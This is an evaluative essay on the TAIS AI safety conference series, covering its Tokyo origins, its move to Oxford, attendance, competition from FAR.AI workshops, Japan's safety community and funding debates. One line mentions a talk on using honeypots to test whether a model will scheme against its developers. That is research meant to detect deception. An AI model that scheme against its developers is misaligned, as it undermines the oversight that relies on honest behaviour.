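The conference was little known at first. AI Safety Tokyo announced it in November 2023 on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment researchers, where the post received six points and no comments. Two prominent bloggers mentioned the conference before it opened. Scott Alexander included a notice in an open thread on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The day before the first talk, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in his newsletter issue *AI #58* that readers could attend virtually, that some "clearly legit people" would be speaking,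 and that he found a few of the talks potentially interesting.

Both notices appeared before the event, so they aren't evidence that it went well. Neither is an endorsement from Austin Chen of Manifund, which also came beforehand. Commenting on AI Safety Tokyo's application for retrospective funding, he said he would fund it up to the minimum. He admired the dedication behind a weekly study group. He also thought the conference was prominent, citing Alexander's notice and the planned attendance of two speakers, Dan Hendrycks and Ryan Kidd, who award AI safety grants through Manifund. At this stage the conference's reputation came mostly from its speakers, as is usually the case for new conferences.

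The signs from after the conference are mixed. In early 2025 Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 370* invited readers to "this year's Tokyo AI Safety conference", as if it were now an annual event, though the notice was only one line long. By AI Safety Tokyo's own account in 2025, researchers passing through Tokyo regularly wrote to the group, and the large American grantmaker Open Philanthropy named the group on its website as the kind of work it would like to fund, though it had never funded the group.

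The best evidence is that established organizations later agreed to work with Noeon, one of the hosts. According to *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2026*, Noeon's partner for the third conference was the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford. The sponsor was MATS, the training programme that Kidd co-directs, so at least one backer knew the Tokyo conference first-hand.

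That is real outside support, but most of it went to Noeon. AI Safety Tokyo was not among the partners. On the published agenda, Blaine William Rogers, the study group's founder, moderated the main panel as a representative of Noeon. The panel included Noeon's chief executive, Andrei Krutikov, along with Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models. Krutikov's place on the panel proves little, because Noeon organized the conference, but the other panelists' willingness to join him does matter. A small company with an unusual approach to AI would have had trouble attracting such panelists in 2023.

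### Willingness to return

The survey provided only slight evidence on goal 4, establishing a Schelling conference. Most respondents said they would come to a TAIS 2025 if there was one. Among the others, one wondered whether it would be in Tokyo again, another said the main obstacle was jet lag, and a third said it would depend on the opportunity cost. A fourth expected to have trouble finding the money but would definitely return with funding or as a speaker with travel paid.

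The organizers speculated that almost everyone would come back if the event was "sufficiently convenient". This is probably true, as it is of most conferences that people have enjoyed. A Schelling conference is one that people attend even when it is inconvenient, because they would lose something by staying away.

TAIS 2025 took place on the afternoon of Saturday 12 April 2025, in a tower in central Tokyo. Ryota Kanai led one of its two workshops, on consciousness. Adam Gleave, founder of the American safety research organization FAR.AI, led the other, on the risks of advanced AI and how to secure it.

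The room seated 120. An early version of the event page, *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2025*, showed 203 people "going" and a waiting list, and a later version showed that 169 "went". Neither number measures attendance. Even 169 is well above the number of seats, and the counter seems to have tracked registrations, some of which people cancelled. Many people who register for free events also don't come. Still, more people wanted to come than the room could hold, whereas the 2024 conference had not filled its 150 places. The figures don't show how many people came back from the year before, which goal 4 depends on.

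TAIS 2026 was a larger event and covered a broader range of subjects. It took place on Thursday 14 May 2026 in Oxford's Examination Schools, with room for 300 people including staff and speakers. It was again free and open to anyone, and poster sessions were scheduled for the lunch hour and all three coffee breaks. Markus Anderljung spoke on regulating frontier AI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh spoke on cooperation between China and the West, and the Oxford Martin group ran a panel on policy in the United States, China and the European Union.

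Four of the eight confirmed speakers came from universities in Oxford, Cambridge and London, and none came from a Japanese institution. None of the eight was among the nine speakers the organizers had named in 2024. The only name familiar from Tokyo was Fazl Barez, who had shared the poster prize there. Speakers normally change from year to year, so this isn't a failure, but the conference has changed its format, its city and most of its speakers within two years, and researchers don't yet have much to plan around. It may settle in Oxford after 2026, and it could then reach goal 4 there with few of the people who came in 2024.

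### Competition from FAR.AI

Researchers already had a regular meeting on alignment in FAR.AI's Alignment Workshops. FAR.AI's list of *Past Events* includes eight of them between February 2023 and July 2026, in San Francisco, New Orleans, Vienna, Santa Cruz, Singapore, San Diego, London and Seoul. The Vienna workshop, three months after TAIS 2024, had 129 participants (Tan, 2024, *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024*). More than 200 people attended in London (*London Alignment Workshop 2026*, 2026) and nearly 200 in Seoul (*Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, 2026).

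FAR.AI held five of the eight next to one of the big machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. This largely solves the problem that the Tokyo respondents described, because the machine-learning conference is already a Schelling point. A researcher already flying to Vienna for ICML can add a day of alignment talks for the price of a hotel room and safely assume that many colleagues will do the same, whereas TAIS 2024 had to persuade people to fly to Tokyo just for the conference.

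There are some signs that the workshops have regulars. Krakovna and Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin group, both attended in Vienna in 2024 and London in 2026. In a testimonial, Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, calls the workshop "my go-to event in alignment". FAR.AI chose that quotation for its own website, but the TAIS organizers would have liked such praise for their conference.

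The two series have sometimes helped each other. Gleave's workshop in Tokyo came eleven days before FAR.AI's event in Singapore, which coincided with ICLR, so a visitor from Europe or America could have attended both on one trip. They overlapped more in Britain, where TAIS 2026 took place ten weeks after FAR.AI's London workshop and about an hour away by train. Trager was on both programmes, and Krakovna spoke at both about using honeypots (staged opportunities to misbehave) to test whether a model will scheme against its developers.

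TAIS does have one clear advantage in its openness. FAR.AI asks people to submit their interest in attending, and the *London Alignment Workshop* was off the record unless a speaker chose otherwise. This suits senior researchers who want to speak freely, but it suits a curious software engineer much less. TAIS took anyone who registered in time and streamed most of its talks, so it could become the usual meeting place for people entering the field even if established researchers still prefer FAR.AI's events. That would be worthwhile, but goal 4 was about people already working in technical safety.

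### The community in Tokyo

More broadly, the organizers hoped for a lasting community of safety researchers in Japan. In its 2025 update on Manifund, AI Safety Tokyo reported that 54 new people had attended its seminars since the first year, bringing the total to about 100 since early 2023. It had 13 regular members and, with the short-lived AI Industry Foundation, had also run 14 seminars for business people, which reached another 31 people.

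Despite this total, average attendance was still seven, the same as in the first year, because new people replaced those who left. In the first year 60% of participants came more than once, but only 16 of the 54 newcomers since then (30%) had done so. This fall matters because a community needs people who stay, though part of it must be due to the timetable. The group had gone from weekly to monthly meetings, and recent arrivals had had few chances to return.

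The group's contacts had improved through several events with the Japan AI Safety Institute, where members met regulators and other officials. The group had also survived the departure of its founder, Rogers, who moved back to Britain in late 2024. Small volunteer groups often collapse when their founder leaves, so this is one of the better signs in the update. Rogers's move may also partly explain the choice of Oxford, and by 2026 Noeon had a British company that handled registration.

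The main weakness was a lack of suitable jobs. Most AI safety groups recruit students, but AI Safety Tokyo mainly reaches mid-career professionals and academics, who have more skills to offer but also more to lose. Many regular members wanted to work on safety but could not find suitable jobs in Japan. A conference can persuade engineers that the field matters, but they will probably stay in their present jobs if nobody is hiring. The group appealed for university supervisors, companies that needed help complying with AI regulations, and multinationals with a safety team and an office in Tokyo.

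Language also divides the community. AI Safety Tokyo holds its study group in English and directs Japanese speakers to ALIGN, which runs one in Japanese. This is sensible, but it means the English-speaking group can grow almost entirely by adding foreign residents.

### Who gets the credit

By 2026 there was far more AI safety activity in Japan than in 2023. Koskinen, now a volunteer director of AI Safety Tokyo, counted about 80 events in the preceding year. He also counted about 35 researchers at Shiba AI Lab, a group that has presented work at ICML and ICLR, and about 25 independent researchers. The conferences may have contributed to this growth.

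An exchange in the comments on AI Safety Tokyo's funding application shows why that is difficult. Rogers was selling an impact certificate, a share in the credit for good work already done, which investors buy in the hope that a larger funder will later pay more for it. A commenter named Jason asked how much of the first year's value was due to Rogers. Jason pointed out that if every contributor sold a certificate, and buyers paid each of them for everything that would not have happened without them, the buyers would pay far more than the total was worth.

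Suppose an engineer moves into safety research after attending both the study group and the conference, and would not have done so if she had missed either one. The organizers of each can then truthfully claim full credit for her career change, and a funder who rewards both in full pays twice for one researcher.

Rogers replied that every impact market has this problem. If one team invents cheap laboratory-grown meat while another lobbies for laws that make ordinary meat expensive, nobody can easily tell which one reduced meat-eating. He then claimed credit for all the successes in his application except those he had explicitly attributed to others. Luis Costigan, who had been involved with the group, vouched for this and disclosed that he was a friend.

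The claim is fair for things Rogers plainly organized, such as the 47 study sessions, but much weaker for changes in the Japanese field as a whole. Rogers himself wrote in the application that language models "exploded" in 2023 and made safety a global priority, and he listed other people's projects in Japan. Safety organizations also grew in Singapore and the Philippines in the same period, without a TAIS. The conferences may have sped up the growth in Japan, but the growth alone doesn't show that they did. The organizers could learn more by asking the researchers at Shiba and elsewhere how they entered the field and what they would have done otherwise.

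### Money or strategy

In 2026 two people working on AI safety in Tokyo published different explanations of what was limiting AI safety work in Japan. Koskinen thought the main problem was a lack of money. After studying the finances of Japanese safety groups for about 120 hours, he estimated that they needed another $2.1 million for 2027, which would let them grow from the equivalent of 2.5 full-time employees to 44.

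His best evidence is that he personally knew about a dozen people who had come to Japan from abroad, done independent safety research for six months, found no funding and left the field. He thought the true number was two to four times as high. Some had already been through MATS or similar programmes, so other funders had paid to train them. People close to him had submitted 20 to 25 grant applications that year, and only tiny ones for venue fees had succeeded. A Western grant could take 50 to 200 hours to win and usually lasted only six to twelve months, so it offered little to someone with a permanent job.

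He proposed a Japanese non-profit that would apply to foreign funders on everyone's behalf and pass the money on. If 20 people each apply to five funders, they write 100 applications. With the non-profit as an intermediary, they would write 20 applications to it, and it would write five to the funders. It would also help people who cannot legally or practically receive foreign grants themselves.

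Koskinen acknowledges that he runs one of the groups that would benefit. The budget looks tight, at about $51,000 for each additional full-time job, since he estimates that employing a mid-career researcher in Japan costs $60,000. Existing budgets might cover some of the difference. Even if the price were somewhat higher, his case would be strong, because the researchers are already in Japan, many of them are working unpaid, and they cost roughly half as much to employ as they would in the United States.

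A research engineer at a Tokyo AI governance company disagreed, arguing that Japan first had to decide which problems it wanted to work on. He also teaches a technical safety course and does research with Shiba, so he knows the volunteers' situation well. He accepted that money was part of the problem, but thought it would change nothing without that decision. Singapore had chosen to concentrate on testing and verifying AI systems. Its safety hub built a prototype and published an audit of a Chinese model, and in July 2026 FAR.AI opened its first foreign office there, though he did not claim a causal link. South Korea's safety institute tests the country's own foundation models every six months. He could not name anything comparable in Japan that would make a talented researcher want to move there, whatever the salary.

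The Japan AI Safety Institute's record supports his argument. According to Koskinen, its supplementary funding rose from about $2.4 million to about $56 million in one year. It has produced testing guides, an evaluation tool and a cooperation agreement with Anthropic, but it has published no evaluations of frontier models and gives no grants. Koskinen blames part-time leaders with jobs at large technology companies, staff with little interest in safety, and ministries that mostly want to attract AI investment, none of which more money would fix.

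But it would help the volunteers. A strategy takes working time, and Koskinen wrote that nobody he knew wanted to spend months lobbying officials for free, though some would do it for a salary. Shiba's researchers have also had work accepted at leading conferences without waiting for a national plan. So the engineer's argument seems right about the government but too strong about the small groups, where a few salaries would probably help immediately.

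If Koskinen is right, another successful TAIS in Tokyo would interest more people in a field that can't employ them, and some would leave within a year. In that case, the organizers would do better to invite funders and employers, or to put their effort into the proposed non-profit. He wrote that the move to Oxford "cuts both ways" because the conference was good enough for Noeon to pitch it there, but Tokyo lacked the funded organizations to keep it. In its own update a year earlier, the group had complained less about a lack of money than about a lack of people with time for big projects, although it added that money would buy some of that time.

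The engineer saw conferences as part of a strategy, because a country has to show its work to others and defend it. In his view, a conference in Japan should be built around research that Japan does unusually well. TAIS 2024 began to do this by advertising Japanese specialities, and Kanai's workshop continued it in 2025. No talk on the Oxford agenda was about singular learning theory, artificial life or consciousness.
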